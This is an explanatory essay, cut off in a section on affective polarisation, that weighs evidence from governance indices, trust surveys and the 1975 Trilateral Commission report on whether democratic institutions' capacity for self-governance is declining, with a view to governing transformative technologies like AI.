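# Is the capacity of institutions for self-governance declining, and what would that mean for governing transformative technologies?

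## What is institutional capacity for self-governance, and what would count as its decline?

Institutional capacity for self-governance is the ability of a society's institutions to reach binding collective decisions, carry them out, and correct them when they go wrong. Legislatures, courts and ministries supply much of it, but so do political parties, trade unions, professional bodies and the organisations through which states deal with one another. State capacity is a narrower term for governments' ability to raise revenue, administer, enforce rules and deliver services. For at least half a century, writers with very different politics have warned that the wider ability is declining in the established democracies. A society that lacked this ability would be badly placed to govern transformative technologies, which are those that could change society about as much as the industrial revolution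 did. The usual candidate is advanced artificial intelligence.

The claim that institutions are losing their capacity for self-governance could mean that they can do less than before, that they can do as much as before but their task now exceeds what they can do, or that they only appear to be failing. Each possibility calls for different evidence and a different remedy, but writers often switch between them without saying so.

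### Deciding, carrying out and correcting

A society can be good at one part of governing and bad at another. In *The Crisis of Democracy*, a report on whether the industrial democracies were still governable, Crozier, Huntington and Watanuki (1975) separated the bargaining that produces a decision from the bargaining that follows when officials apply it. The two involve different people with different interests, so a coalition can win a sensible decision and get a different result when officials apply it. Correcting a policy takes a further skill. The Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research to the public, describes state capacity as the ability to adopt policies, implement them and change course.

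The same 1975 report shows why the capacity for self-governance depends on more than the state. A government that wants a national wage policy needs union leaders whose members will follow them. If the unions are in disarray and wildcat strikes are common, even a ministry with able staff can't make the policy work.

*The Secular Decline of the American State* (Sitaraman, 2025) lists four abilities to look for in a government. A capable state acts according to reason and law rather than favour or whim. It delivers services such as healthcare, clean water and personal security. It restrains the harm that private parties do to each other, from violence to fraud. It also adapts its own structures as technologies, populations and needs change. A state could keep the first three abilities for years and still fall behind because it didn't adapt.

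The size of the state is often used as a stand-in for capacity, but it is a poor measure. The American chapter of *The Crisis of Democracy* reports that total government spending in the United States rose from 27 to 33 percent of gross national product between 1965 and 1974, while government purchases of goods and services rose only from 20 to 22 percent. Much of the growth went into transfer payments such as welfare and social security. The chapter argues that the government's authority shrank over the same years.

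Democracy is also distinct from capacity, and the two have to be measured separately to test how they are related. Crozier and colleagues described Sweden as a democracy with an impressive ability to handle complex problems, and Italy as a democracy whose weak bureaucracy and unstable politics could hardly take decisions at all. In Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, fifteen-year-olds had the highest mathematics scores in the 2022 round of PISA, the OECD's international school tests. Democracy and capacity are still linked. Kelemen and Knutsen (2026), in *Which Aspects of State Capacity Matter for Democratic Survival?*, summarise a statistical study of regimes since 1789, which found that democracies with impartial administrations that recruit on merit were less likely to fall to their own elected leaders, but no less likely to fall to coups and other outside challengers.

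Trust is the third thing people confuse with capacity. American trust in government plunged in the 1960s and 1970s, as Morris Fiorina recounts in the Hoover Institution's *An Era of Pessimism*, yet the same government landed astronauts on the moon during that plunge. Today only four in ten people in OECD countries trust their national government, according to OECD figures cited by the Economics Observatory, although the group includes many of the world's best-administered states. Trust still matters to capacity, because people who distrust a government comply less readily with its taxes, laws and public-health rules. But trust is only one influence on what institutions can do, so a fall in trust does not prove that they do less.

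### Absolute and relative decline

Absolute decline means institutions can do less than before. Relative decline means they can do as much as before, or more, but the tasks they face have grown faster. The capacity gap is the difference between what governing a given problem requires and what institutions can do, and it can widen in either case.

Claims of relative decline compare what institutions can do with what they have to do. The comparison resembles a race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that in her country one has to run flat out to stay in the same place. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson made the "Red Queen effect" a term of political theory in their book *The Narrow Corridor*, but they use it for a race between the state and society. As MIT News describes it, state capacity and society develop in tandem, and liberty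 survives only where the two stay roughly in balance. The growing task is a cause of this race, since new problems requiring collective action push both the state and its citizens' power over it to grow, as a Cato Institute review of the book explains.

Suppose institutions' capacity and the demands of their task both start at 100, and capacity grows by 1 percent a year while the demands grow by 3 percent. After 35 years, capacity is 142 and the demands are 281. The institutions have improved every year, but they can now meet only about half of the demands.

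If a society's task stays constant while its capacity shrinks by 1 percent a year, its ratio after 35 years is 0.70. Relative decline can thus leave a society worse placed than absolute decline, so showing that governments do more than they used to does not answer the worry. But the result is very sensitive to how fast the task grows. If the task in the first example grows by 2 percent instead of 3, the ratio ends at 0.71, and there is no agreed way to measure how fast the task of governing grows. Some of that growth is chosen, as when voters ask the state to guarantee more, but a new disease or weapon enlarges the task regardless of what voters want.

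Relative decline may also lead to absolute decline, even without an external shock. *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty*, a Liberal Currents essay on Acemoglu and Robinson's book, describes a loop in which the state's capacity falls short of what society demands, citizens grant it less power and fewer resources, it performs worse, and the poor performance confirms their doubts. This mechanism is plausible but unmeasured.

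### How the baseline and the evidence change the verdict

A claim of decline needs a starting date, and the choice of date can determine the answer. American trust in government, for example, has collapsed since the mid-1960s, but a series that starts at the end of the 1970s shows a partial recovery for about two decades before trust falls again. A series that starts in 1990 begins in a decade when, as Fiorina recalls, few observers worried about a crisis of democracy and presidential candidates debated school uniforms, so almost anything later looks bad by comparison. A series that starts in 2010 leaves out the 2008 crash and the damage it did to public faith in economic experts, so a failure to recover since then would look like stability.

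Sitaraman dates American decline from the late 1960s or early 1970s, with the moon landings as a symbolic high point, and grants that the exact date is arbitrary. In their 1975 report, Crozier and colleagues described a crisis of governability in almost the same years. They can both be right about the facts, because Sitaraman considers what the state attempted and achieved, while Crozier and colleagues consider its authority over its citizens.

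The kind of evidence thus matters as much as the date. Evidence can concern inputs (money and staff), processes (how officials reach and apply decisions), outcomes (what happens to people) or perceptions (what citizens or experts believe). Democracy Digest's *Ungovernability at root of the crisis of democracy?* relays a comparison from *The Economist* in which a later period looks better than the 1970s on outcomes but worse on process. In the 1970s inflation, unemployment and strikes were bad, but government mostly kept working. In the later period inflation was low and jobs were plentiful, but governments were in stalemate.

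Specialists disagree about which kind of measure to trust. In *What Is Governance?* (2013), Fukuyama considered assessing the quality of a state by its procedures, its capacity (resources and professional skill), its outputs, or the autonomy of its bureaucracy. He rejected outputs and proposed using capacity and autonomy together. His paper set off a dispute. The World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* framed it as a choice between starting upstream, with the machinery of the state, and starting downstream, with its results.

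The Economics Observatory notes that in many countries, performance during the Covid-19 pandemic did not match earlier measures of preparedness, which is a bad sign for upstream measures. But results are also hard to interpret. Peru and Mongolia have similar incomes per head, but from 2020 to 2022 Peru had 45 percent more deaths than expected and Mongolia had 1.4 percent more. The World Bank's index of government effectiveness, which records perceptions of public services and the civil service, statistically accounts for 29 percent of the variation in excess deaths between countries, compared with 15 percent for income per head. The perceptions evidently capture something real, but they leave about 70 percent of the variation unexplained.

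### The warning of 1975

*The Crisis of Democracy* is the best-known earlier version of the claim, and it is old enough that its forecasts can now be checked. It came out of the Trilateral Commission, which private citizens from Western Europe, Japan and North America founded in 1973 to promote cooperation among the three regions. A year later the Commission set up a task force on the governability of democracies. The sociologist Michel Crozier wrote on Western Europe, the political scientist Samuel Huntington on the United States and the sociologist Joji Watanuki on Japan. The mood was pessimistic, and Willy Brandt, who resigned as West German chancellor in 1974, reportedly thought democracy in Western Europe would last only another twenty or thirty years.

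In its central sentence, *The Crisis of Democracy* describes a relative decline: "The demands on democratic government grow, while the capacity of democratic government stagnates." Crozier attributed this to overload. Economic growth and faster information had enabled many more groups to organise and press their claims, and governments could no longer keep them at a distance. European states had few lower-level bodies able to settle disputes, so even minor conflicts reached ministers. Each additional decision made the state more vulnerable by giving some group another chance to threaten disruption.

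Huntington's account of the United States centred on what he called the democratic surge of the 1960s, a wave of protest, new organisations and claims to equality. Americans asked more of government and had less confidence in it. He doubted that Vietnam and Watergate could explain this, because political participation had begun to rise, and trust to fall, before the United States was heavily involved in Vietnam. Black Americans also turned against the war well before whites did, yet white confidence in government fell first.

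In places the report makes the stronger claim that capacity has declined in absolute terms. Crozier compared two decisions about public transport in Paris. The decision to build the first underground line, in the 1890s, followed a slow, open political fight and turned out well financially, economically and socially. In the 1960s officials chose a regional express network in near secrecy, amid lobbying and quarrels between departments, and got markedly poorer returns on a problem that was technically no harder. Crozier saw a dramatic decline in the ability to make rational decisions. This is the right kind of evidence because the task was much the same both times, but it covers only two decisions in one city, and he conceded in the same chapter that in many areas governments still did well compared with their predecessors.

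The task force listed seven areas for action. Its milder proposals included better economic planning, more varied party funding, reform of working conditions and an institute where democracies could learn from each other. It went further in calling for stronger political leadership, including a more centralised Congress, and for restoring a "balance" with the press through the government's right to withhold information, the return of libel law for officials, and press councils. It also suggested that universities either fit their programmes to future jobs or lower their graduates' expectations. Huntington traced some American problems to an "excess of democracy". He thought democracies had always relied on some groups staying out of politics, and that as those groups came in, everyone would have to show more self-restraint.

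Members of the Commission attacked the draft when they met in Kyoto in May 1975. Ralf Dahrendorf, the director of the London School of Economics, asked whether democratic governments had ever had the powers that the report proposed to restore. If they had not, the proposals would expand government power rather than restore it. He opposed cutting back education or making the media more dependent on government. He thought the trouble was that important decisions had moved to the international level, and to giant companies and unions, beyond the control of national parliaments. Others blamed poor leadership rather than citizens who demanded too much. One of them thought that, so soon after Watergate, the excesses of officials were a better subject than those of citizens. Huntington replied that American citizens' groups had never been so assertive and that the balance of power had clearly shifted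 away from government.

Things then got worse, as Fiorina tells it in his Hoover Institution essay. Britain had its winter of strikes in 1978–79, and the United States faced a second oil shock and the hostage crisis in Iran. By the 1990s, though, the talk of crisis had largely stopped and American trust had partly recovered. Huntington had predicted that the surge would moderate. Fiorina credits elections, because Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan won clearly, kept to their programmes through bad early years, and won again when the economy improved. He also cites France under François Mitterrand, with less confidence. Three countries are thin evidence for a recovery across the West. The British and American governments may also have narrowed the gap partly by taking on less, since both deregulated and Britain sold state industries.

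Fiorina, writing while Theresa May struggled with Brexit, found that much of the old description applied again. Disorder was milder than in 1968, but leaders were at least as weak and citizens probably more alienated. Interest groups had multiplied, and parties found it harder to combine the groups' demands into a programme.

### What repeated warnings can show

A widespread feeling that democracies are ungovernable is weak evidence of decline, because the same feeling has appeared before periods of recovery. Those recoveries do not show that the feeling was mistaken each time, since a correct alarm can move voters or politicians to act. As Crozier and colleagues pointed out, pessimism that proved unfounded in the past may be well founded now, and the reverse. The record is also biased, because people can look back calmly on old warnings only in democracies that survived, which excludes cases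 like Weimar Germany.

Better evidence would have to separate the three possible claims. If capacity is falling, comparisons like the Paris one should show institutions taking longer, spending more or achieving less than they once did on the same sort of law, inspection or public work. The pattern should appear in several of the four abilities, under governments of different parties, and from more than one baseline. Falling trust would not be enough to show that capacity had declined.

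If the task is outpacing capacity, institutions should handle familiar work as well as before, or better, while unsolved new problems accumulate. For instance, they should take longer to agree on a binding response after recognising a hazard, or a growing share of problems should need agreements that are never reached. This claim also requires a measure of the task other than public expectations, because otherwise any rise in expectations would count as institutional failure.

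If the decline is an illusion, institutions should do their old work as well as before and respond to new problems as quickly as they used to, even as opinion of them worsens. The apparent decline should also shrink when researchers change the baseline or replace perceptions with records of what institutions did. Poor data cannot show that the decline is an illusion, because a lack of good evidence for decline is not evidence of stability. The same one of the three claims need not hold everywhere. The Economics Observatory stresses that capacity varies by function as well as by country. A state might well collect taxes better than it did in 1970, build railways worse, and have no working procedure for a technology that did not exist then.

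## Do cross-country measures show governments becoming less capable?

The broadest recent measure shows almost no change in the world's average state capacity since 2000. The 2026 Berggruen Governance Index (BGI), produced by the Berggruen Institute think tank, the Hertie School in Berlin and the University of California, Los Angeles, scores 145 countries on a 100-point scale from 2000 to 2023. Democracy News Alliance's *Good news, bad news* (2026) reports that average state capacity moved from 48 to 49, rising in 56 countries and falling in 57.

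This is evidence against a general absolute decline, but its strength depends on how researchers produce such numbers and whether other indices show the same pattern.

### How researchers build a governance index

Researchers can't observe state capacity directly, so they infer it from things it should affect. Some use administrative data, such as how much tax a state collects or whether it holds a regular census. Others use ratings by country experts, or surveys of firms and households about bribes, courts and public services. All of these measures can mislead. A country rich in oil may collect little tax because it doesn't need to, and an expert may rate a government higher because its economy is booming.

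A latent-variable model combines the clues into one estimate of the hidden quantity. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) are the best-known example. They cover six aspects of governance: government effectiveness, political stability, rule of law, control of corruption, regulatory quality, and voice and accountability. The WGI draw only on perceptions, from surveys and expert ratings. For each aspect, the model treats a source's score for a country as

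score = a + b × (g + e)

where g is the true quality of the country's governance, e is the source's error about that country, and a and b translate g into the source's own scale. The published figure is a weighted average of the sources, in which the more reliable ones count for more.

Suppose two sources rate the same country on a common scale, where the average country scores 0 and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 1. The first source rates the country 1.0 and the second rates it −0.5. If the error variance is 0.25 for the first source and 1.0 for the second, the model gives the first four times the weight. It also pulls the estimate towards the world average, because an extreme rating is more likely to contain a large error. The resulting estimate is 0.58 with a standard error of 0.41, so the country could plausibly be slightly below average or far above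 it. Adding sources narrows this margin of error, but small year-to-year changes often still fall within it.

The model estimates how reliable a source is from how closely it agrees with the others. This works if the sources make independent mistakes. If experts at several organisations read the same news, or each other's reports, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the model will overestimate how reliable these sources are.

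A more serious limit of the WGI is that, for most of their history, they couldn't show a worldwide trend. The World Bank's researchers set the world average to zero in every year, so each score measured only how a country compared with the others. If every government had got worse by the same amount, no score would have changed. Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay, who created the indicators, defended the choice by arguing that the underlying sources showed no clear worldwide trend. That is some evidence of stability, but it comes from the sources, not the published scores.

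### More public goods from the same capacity

The BGI scores state capacity, democratic accountability and public goods separately, while other indices often mix them. It defines state capacity as the ability to tax, borrow and spend, control territory, run honest and competent bureaucracies, and apply the law predictably. The average score for democratic accountability slipped from 65 to 64. Public goods include healthcare, education, infrastructure, environmental sustainability and conditions for employment. According to Democracy News Alliance, the average score for public goods rose from 58 to 69, with improvements in 135 countries and slight declines in only four.

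Governments deliver much more even though their capacity is flat, possibly because a weak state can achieve better results with foreign aid, borrowed money or medicines that other countries developed. UCLA Luskin's *Release of 2026 Berggruen Governance Index* (2026) notes that public goods improved most where state capacity was weakest. Democracy News Alliance's *For the sake of democracy, Europe must get its governance act together* (2026), an account of the index's European edition, reports that countries in Central and Eastern Europe and the Balkans relied partly on funds from Brussels, while others went into debt to improve quality of life.

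But a flat score on the index could also miss real improvement in what a state can do. A health ministry that reaches more of its people than it did in 2000 has probably learned something about running clinics, whoever paid for them.

Capacity and delivery can also diverge within a single country. Democracy News Alliance's *Fiscal strength doesn't guarantee public goods delivery, US study finds* (2026) reports that the BGI's researchers applied the same three-part scheme to the fifty American states and found only limited correlation between the parts. All fifty states operate under one federal constitution, so differences between national political systems cannot explain the divergence.

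The BGI also sorts countries by their pattern of scores into four groups: consolidated democracies, democracies with weak capacity, authoritarian and hybrid states, and poor states with low scores throughout. Only 21 of the 145 countries ended the period in a different group, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Global Governance Report Highlights Future Shock Risks as Democratic Accountability Slips* (2026). Berggruen Institute's *2026 Berggruen Governance Index* (2026) reports that Jamaica was the only country to join the consolidated democracies, while Argentina, Botswana, Hungary, Poland and Hong Kong left.

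However, the number of moves depends on where the researchers set the boundaries between groups. When the same team grouped 39 European countries separately, 12 moved up a group between 2000 and 2023, including Estonia, Italy and Portugal. Better public services explained most of these moves.

Hertie School's *Living standards rise as democracy and state capacity lag* (2026) also claims that capacity has declined in relative terms, with a widening gap between countries' exposure to global problems, such as climate change and economic volatility, and their institutions' capacity to respond. This claim is less secure than the finding that average capacity has barely changed, because exposure to future shocks is partly a forecast.

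### Why other indices give different answers

The Chandler Good Government Index began in 2021 and covers 133 countries. In *Global Governance Performance Hits Five-Year High, But Fiscal Pressures Remain* (PR Newswire, 2026), its publishers announced the broadest annual improvement so far. But according to the same release, only 43 percent of the 104 countries in the index since 2021 have a higher overall score now than they did then, and five of the seven parts of the index have declined.

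Much of that decline lies outside state capacity in the narrow sense. The five falling parts cover public finances, attractiveness to business, international influence, leadership and foresight, and laws and policies. Public finances do affect capacity, and 70 percent of the countries have weaker ones than in 2021. But Strong Institutions, the part that covers institutional quality and policy implementation, improved, as did the part that tracks results for citizens. The index also has a short history. Governments were still spending heavily on the pandemic in 2021, so a comparison with that year can't separate the pandemic's after-effects from a longer trend.

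The Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI), from a German foundation, covers 137 developing and post-communist countries. Country experts write reports and score governments from 1 to 10, including on steering capability, which means setting priorities, implementing them and learning from experience. *Repression meets resistance* (Donner, Hartmann and Plate, 2026) reports that over the two years to January 2025, 50 governments improved on at least one of these and 36 declined. The index leaves out the United States, Japan and most of Western Europe, so it can't show whether the oldest democracies are declining.

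The recent improvement has reversed only part of the decline since before the pandemic. At the start of the decade, 35 percent of governments failed to carry out most or all of their stated priorities. That share rose to 44 percent in the 2024 edition and has since fallen only to 42 percent.

The BTI and the BGI show opposite trends in public services, probably because they cover different things over different periods. Using the BTI, Donner and colleagues found that basic administration and infrastructure fell by about 0.4 points on the 10-point scale over the past decade, in both lasting democracies and lasting autocracies. The BGI's public goods score rose by 11 points out of 100. The BTI rates the state's provision of basics such as water, electricity, transport and administration, while the BGI also counts broader results in health, education and employment. The BGI also starts in 2000,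 so its increase includes fifteen years of change that the BTI comparison leaves out.

The BTI does more than most indices to measure how hard it is to govern each country. It rates structural constraints, such as deep poverty, poor infrastructure and weak education, separately from the government's performance. Over two decades, these constraints have worsened to a record level. Conflict has also spread. The number of countries with little conflict fell from 48 to 24, although the number with intense conflict rose only from 14 to 17. This supports the view that governing has become harder in the countries the BTI covers. But a government that performs badly can itself deepen poverty and conflict, so these figures may partly reflect governments' own capacity.

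Two academic series reach much further back. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2019), the political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman used a latent-variable model to estimate state capacity from 1960 to 2015. They wanted a measure that other researchers could use to study how capacity affects growth, war and democracy, so they avoided composite indices such as the WGI, which mix capacity with regime type or with the outcomes being studied. The economists Colin O'Reilly and Ryan Murphy used expert-coded historical data to build a series from 1789 to 2018. Both series are useful for studying how modern states grew, but both stop before the pandemic, and Hanson and Sigman's stops before most of the decline that current writers fear.

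High correlations between indices can hide such differences. In *Good data on good government*, Dolan (2024) compared eight measures of capacity, democracy and general quality of government across 153 countries and found that a single underlying factor accounted for nearly all the information in them. The indices therefore give broadly similar pictures of which countries are well governed. Any reasonable index will rank Denmark above Haiti, but two that do so can still differ on whether Denmark's government is getting worse.

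Even for comparisons between countries, the choice of index can change a conclusion. Dolan tested whether capacity rises faster once a country is fairly democratic. He found that it did when he measured democracy with V-Dem's index or one of his own, but not when he used a measure built from the WGI.

### The American fall in liberal democracy

The United States' score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24 percent in 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* (2026), a summary of the annual report from V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem's researchers consider this the fastest decline on record for an established democracy. The index combines the quality of elections with the rule of law, civil liberties and checks on the executive. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts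 help V-Dem measure democracy.

The liberal parts of the index account for most of the fall. V-Dem's report cites the rapid concentration of power in the presidency, weaker checks and balances, intimidation of judges, and attacks on the press and universities. V-Dem's experts assess elections only in years with a national election, so the 2025 score doesn't yet reflect any change in how Americans vote.

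Liberal democracy can decline in a country without its government becoming less capable. A president who bypasses Congress may carry out a policy faster than one who bargains with it. Dolan gives the example of a government that could earn a high capacity score by successfully suppressing every religion but one.

A country can also combine high-quality democracy with weaker state capacity. The Berggruen Institute's *The Governance Triangle* says South Africa has one of the world's highest scores for quality of democracy, but that corruption and an incompetent bureaucracy reduce its state capacity.

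In practice, though, democracy and state capacity are hard to separate fully. V-Dem's report also describes a politicised American civil service, and officials chosen for loyalty may be worse at their jobs. Researchers also classify the same facts differently. Dolan splits the WGI into two groups and puts rule of law and control of corruption under liberal democracy, whereas the BGI counts honest administration and predictable law as part of state capacity. If American courts became less predictable, that would count as a loss of capacity under the BGI's definition but a loss of democracy under Dolan's.

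Checks and balances matter even more for institutions' ability to correct mistakes, because legislatures, courts and journalists expose errors that officials would prefer to hide. Donner and colleagues argue that governments that narrow public debate reduce their ability to learn and adapt. If they are right, the American fall in checks and balances could reduce institutional capacity without at first making the government slower to carry out its decisions, including bad ones.

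### Whether the experts have become gloomier

Critics of V-Dem and similar projects suspect that part of the recorded decline in democracy comes from how experts score countries rather than from real change. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng tested this by looking for a global decline in indicators that require little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments imprison. They found little sign of one over the previous decade. They suggested that, as talk of democratic backsliding spread, experts might have begun to give the same conduct lower scores.

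V-Dem researchers replied that the chosen facts miss much of backsliding. A leader can take over the courts and public broadcasting without cancelling an election or abolishing a term limit. They also found little evidence that V-Dem's experts had become generally harsher in their ratings over time.

Hungary illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. Hungarian voters ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power in April 2026, despite his party's manipulation of public and private media (Anheier, Knudsen and Saraceno 2026, *¿Democracia, autocracia o algo más?*). By a count of elections that incumbents lose, this would be a sign of democratic health. But the BTI's experts had lowered Hungary's score for the separation of powers by 6 points on a 10-point scale since 2006. The election result shows that Hungarians could still remove their government, but not that the courts and regulators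 had stayed independent.

Little and Meng's test is a useful check on claims about a global average, since a large worldwide decline should have some visible effect on elections and arrests. It is much weaker evidence about a particular country, where most of the damage may be in things that only a knowledgeable observer can assess. Their explanation fits the American fall less well than it would fit a slow global decline, because a gradual change in experts' standards can't easily produce a drop of 24 percent in one year. It is still possible that the mood of the experts who rate the United States changed suddenly.

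The same doubt applies to capacity, because many capacity measures also rely on expert opinion. Here it weakens the case for decline. If experts have become gloomier about government in general, they have probably scored recent governments too low, and a flat average score would then mean that capacity had improved somewhat.

### China and other autocracies

The BTI gives little support to the claim, made by some admirers of strong leaders, that autocracies are gaining capacity while democracies lose it. It rates the efficiency of governments by how well they use their resources, coordinate policy and fight corruption. Of 77 autocracies, only Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Rwanda score above the average of the 60 democracies, and China matches that average. The comparison favors the autocracies, because the BTI leaves out most of the richest and oldest democracies.

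Autocracies do relatively well at coordination. Rwanda and Saudi Arabia both score 7 out of 10, and a strict hierarchy can prevent the gridlock that has hurt coordination in democracies such as Bolivia and Colombia. But hierarchies need loyal people in key posts, and filling posts by loyalty wastes talent and money. Donner and colleagues describe how Bangladesh's former government moved officials it thought close to the opposition into posts with full salaries and no duties.

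The trends don't favour autocracies either. Over the past decade, lasting autocracies slightly strengthened their monopoly on the use of force, while their public services declined about as much as those of lasting democracies. Among the democracies, the decline in services came mainly from countries such as Hungary, Lebanon, Mexico and Namibia, where democracy had also weakened.

These ratings may be biased against autocracies, because the BTI treats democracy and a market economy as the goals of development. But China is also unexceptional in Dolan's comparison, which uses an average that includes measures without those goals. It ranks 46th of 153 countries on capacity, behind Botswana, Malaysia and Bulgaria, and 119th on liberal democracy. China stands out because its capacity is high for such an undemocratic country.

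Few of the more capable autocracies offer a model that other countries could copy. In Dolan's list of the ten countries whose capacity most exceeds what their level of democracy would predict, all except Singapore are major oil exporters or have communist or post-communist systems. There are five countries in each group, with Kazakhstan counted in both.

A country can rank low and still progress quickly. China has improved public goods for decades without becoming more accountable, which some theorists regard as impossible in the long run. Democracy Digest's *‘Autocratic fallacy’ defied?* reports an analysis, based on an earlier edition of the BGI, that found China had so far defied their prediction. The 2026 edition places China among 29 authoritarian and hybrid states whose quality of life is comparable to that of democracies with weak capacity. Corruption holds down the quality of government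 in all but a few of the 29.

None of these comparisons proves that democracy makes states capable. Democracies also tend to be richer, and money pays for competent officials.

### Which countries declined and which improved

The BGI has the longest lists of countries that rose or fell, but it ranks them on all three of its scores combined. The largest overall falls between 2000 and 2023 were in Nicaragua, Venezuela, Hong Kong, Hungary and Turkey. Democracy collapsed or badly eroded in most of these places, so the ranking can't show how much capacity they lost. Gambia, Bhutan, Georgia, Iraq and Tunisia rose the most. Iraq's rise depends heavily on the baseline, because the comparison starts when Saddam Hussein was in power.

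Steering capability has risen more recently in Brazil, Poland, Guatemala and Bangladesh, all of which had changed governments after a more authoritarian period. Syria recorded the largest two-year increase in the BTI, from a very low base, after the fall of the Assad regime. Several unstable Latin American democracies declined over the same two years. Twelve governments, including those of Estonia, Chile, South Korea and Taiwan, kept a perfect score for public services throughout the past decade, despite the pandemic.

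State capacity in rich democracies is closer to stagnating at a high level than to collapsing. Europe's average score for quality of government is 56 percent above the average elsewhere, but its state capacity has stalled since 2010. Estonia improved by combining entry into the European Union with fiscal discipline, low corruption and digital government. Greece lost capacity during its debt crisis and the austerity that its lenders demanded.

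Perceived corruption has also worsened in the region. Since 2012, it has risen significantly in 13 countries of Western Europe and the EU and fallen significantly in only seven, according to Transparency International, a campaign group that ranks countries by how corrupt their public sectors appear (Euronews, *EU remains least corrupt but anti-graft progress stalls, report warns*, 2026).

Some large countries have also slipped in the Chandler index. In 2026 Britain fell out of the top 20 for the first time, to 21st, and France dropped from 19th to 22nd, while Germany held 7th place. A country can lose rank without getting worse if others improve faster. But the release also describes gradual erosion across several aspects of government in some established leaders in Europe and North America.

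Among the large rich democracies, the evidence of absolute decline is strongest for the United States. It ranks 19th of 145 countries in the BGI overall, between Italy and Latvia. Democracy News Alliance's *Governance study* (2026) reports that American state capacity had fallen below its historical level, and below that of Northern Europe's rich democracies, before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The BGI's figures end in 2023, so they don't include the effects of his later cuts to agencies responsible for tax collection, health and disaster response.

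## Have citizens become less able to act together?

Even a government with able staff and sound finances can fail unless its citizens follow most rules without an official watching, cooperate in ways no law can compel, and live with decisions they voted against. Surveys suggest that people in many democracies have lost trust in parliaments and governments, but the evidence that they have become less able to act together is much weaker.

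### Why governments depend on willing citizens

Taxes show why enforcement isn't enough. Suppose a plumber can save $1,000 by hiding income, has a 2 percent chance of being caught, and would then owe $2,000 in back tax and penalties. Cheating would gain the plumber $960 on average. It would remain profitable until the chance of being caught reached 50 percent, and no tax authority audits half the population. Most people pay anyway, partly because they believe that others pay too and that the government will spend the money reasonably well. If they stop believing this, the state must spend far more on enforcement to collect the same revenue.

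Some cooperation is beyond the reach of enforcement altogether. Officials tracing an epidemic, for example, depend on patients to say honestly whom they met.

Elections also settle disputes only if the losers obey the winners. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. People can tolerate defeat if they expect the winners to respect their rights and face another fair vote. If they expect neither, they have a reason to block or evade the winners' decisions, and a law can pass without its opponents obeying it.

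### Which institutions lost trust

The longest series on trust concerns the United States. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell 2025) compiles polls by the Pew Research Center and others since 1958, when 73 percent of Americans trusted the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". The share reached 77 percent in 1964, fell to 25 percent by October 1980, and stood at 17 percent in September 2025. So 52 of the 60 points lost since 1964 were lost by 1980, long before social media existed. Trust has recovered several times, reaching 60 percent in one poll a month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but it has stayed at or below 30 percent since 2007.

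Much of the change in trust in government depends on who is president. In May 2024, under Joe Biden, 35 percent of Democrats and 11 percent of Republicans trusted the government. By early February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, 15 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans did. Many people must have been judging the president, because federal agencies can't have changed that much in three weeks.

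The same polls are a rough test of whether voters accept defeat. In October 1964, with a Democrat in the White House, 73 percent of Republicans trusted the government. In September 2025, with a Republican in the White House, only 9 percent of Democrats did, the lowest share on record for their party. But the winners have lost trust too, with only 26 percent of Republicans trusting the government.

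Measured levels of trust depend on how the question is worded. Partnership for Public Service's *The State of Public Trust in Government 2025* (2025) used different wording from Pew's and found that 31 percent of Democrats trusted the federal government, far more than in either of Pew's polls that year. Pew sets a demanding standard by counting people who trust the government "some of the time" as distrustful. But its question has stayed the same since 1958, so the wording can't explain the fall in trust.

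Trust in government looks steadier in other rich democracies, at least since 2021, when the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began its trust survey (OECD 2026). In the 2025 wave, an average of 40 percent of people across 33 countries had high or moderately high trust in their national government, meaning 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10. Another 43 percent had low or no trust. In the 18 countries with figures for all three waves, the share with high or moderately high trust was 43.2 percent in 2021, 40.8 percent in 2023 and 42.7 percent in 2025. Trust changed much more in some countries, rising 22 points in Japan since 2021. The survey leaves out the United States, and most countries used online quota samples rather than random ones. The first wave may also be an unusually high baseline, because the pandemic seems to have lifted trust in many countries.

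Political scientists have long disagreed about the long-term trend in trust outside the United States, partly because they measured it in different institutions. A 2025 study by Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues, summarised in The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world*, pooled 3,377 surveys from 143 countries. It separated representative institutions, such as parliaments, from those that implement decisions, such as the police. Across the democracies in the data, trust in parliament fell by about 8 percentage points between 1990 and 2019, and trust in government by about 7. Trust in the civil service rose by about 5 points and trust in the police by more than 12, while trust in the legal system showed no clear trend.

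The size of the fall is uncertain, since another of their methods put it at 18 points for parliament, but all their methods showed a decline. Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies, including France, Brazil and South Korea, and rose in six: Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Most of the other countries showed no clear trend. Trust in the legal system, one of the implementing institutions, has also fallen in many countries in Eastern Europe and Latin America and, more recently, apparently in the United States.

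The OECD found a similar ranking of trust in 2025. Two-thirds of people trusted the armed forces, 63 percent the police, 54 percent the courts and 45 percent the civil service. Among people who had recently used administrative services, such as passport applications, 68 percent were satisfied. Only 42 percent of people thought their government was likely to regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately.

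If trust matters as the tax example suggests, these results point to more trouble reaching collective decisions than carrying out routine ones. People still trust officers and clerks, but fewer trust the politicians who would have to ask them for sacrifices.

### Dislike between supporters of rival parties

Affective polarisation is dislike of supporters of other parties, rather than disagreement over policy. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, measured it in twelve rich democracies using 149 surveys that asked people how they felt about each party. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. For each respondent who identified with a party, they subtracted each rival party's score from the score of the respondent's own party, then averaged these gaps, giving more weight to rivals with more supporters.

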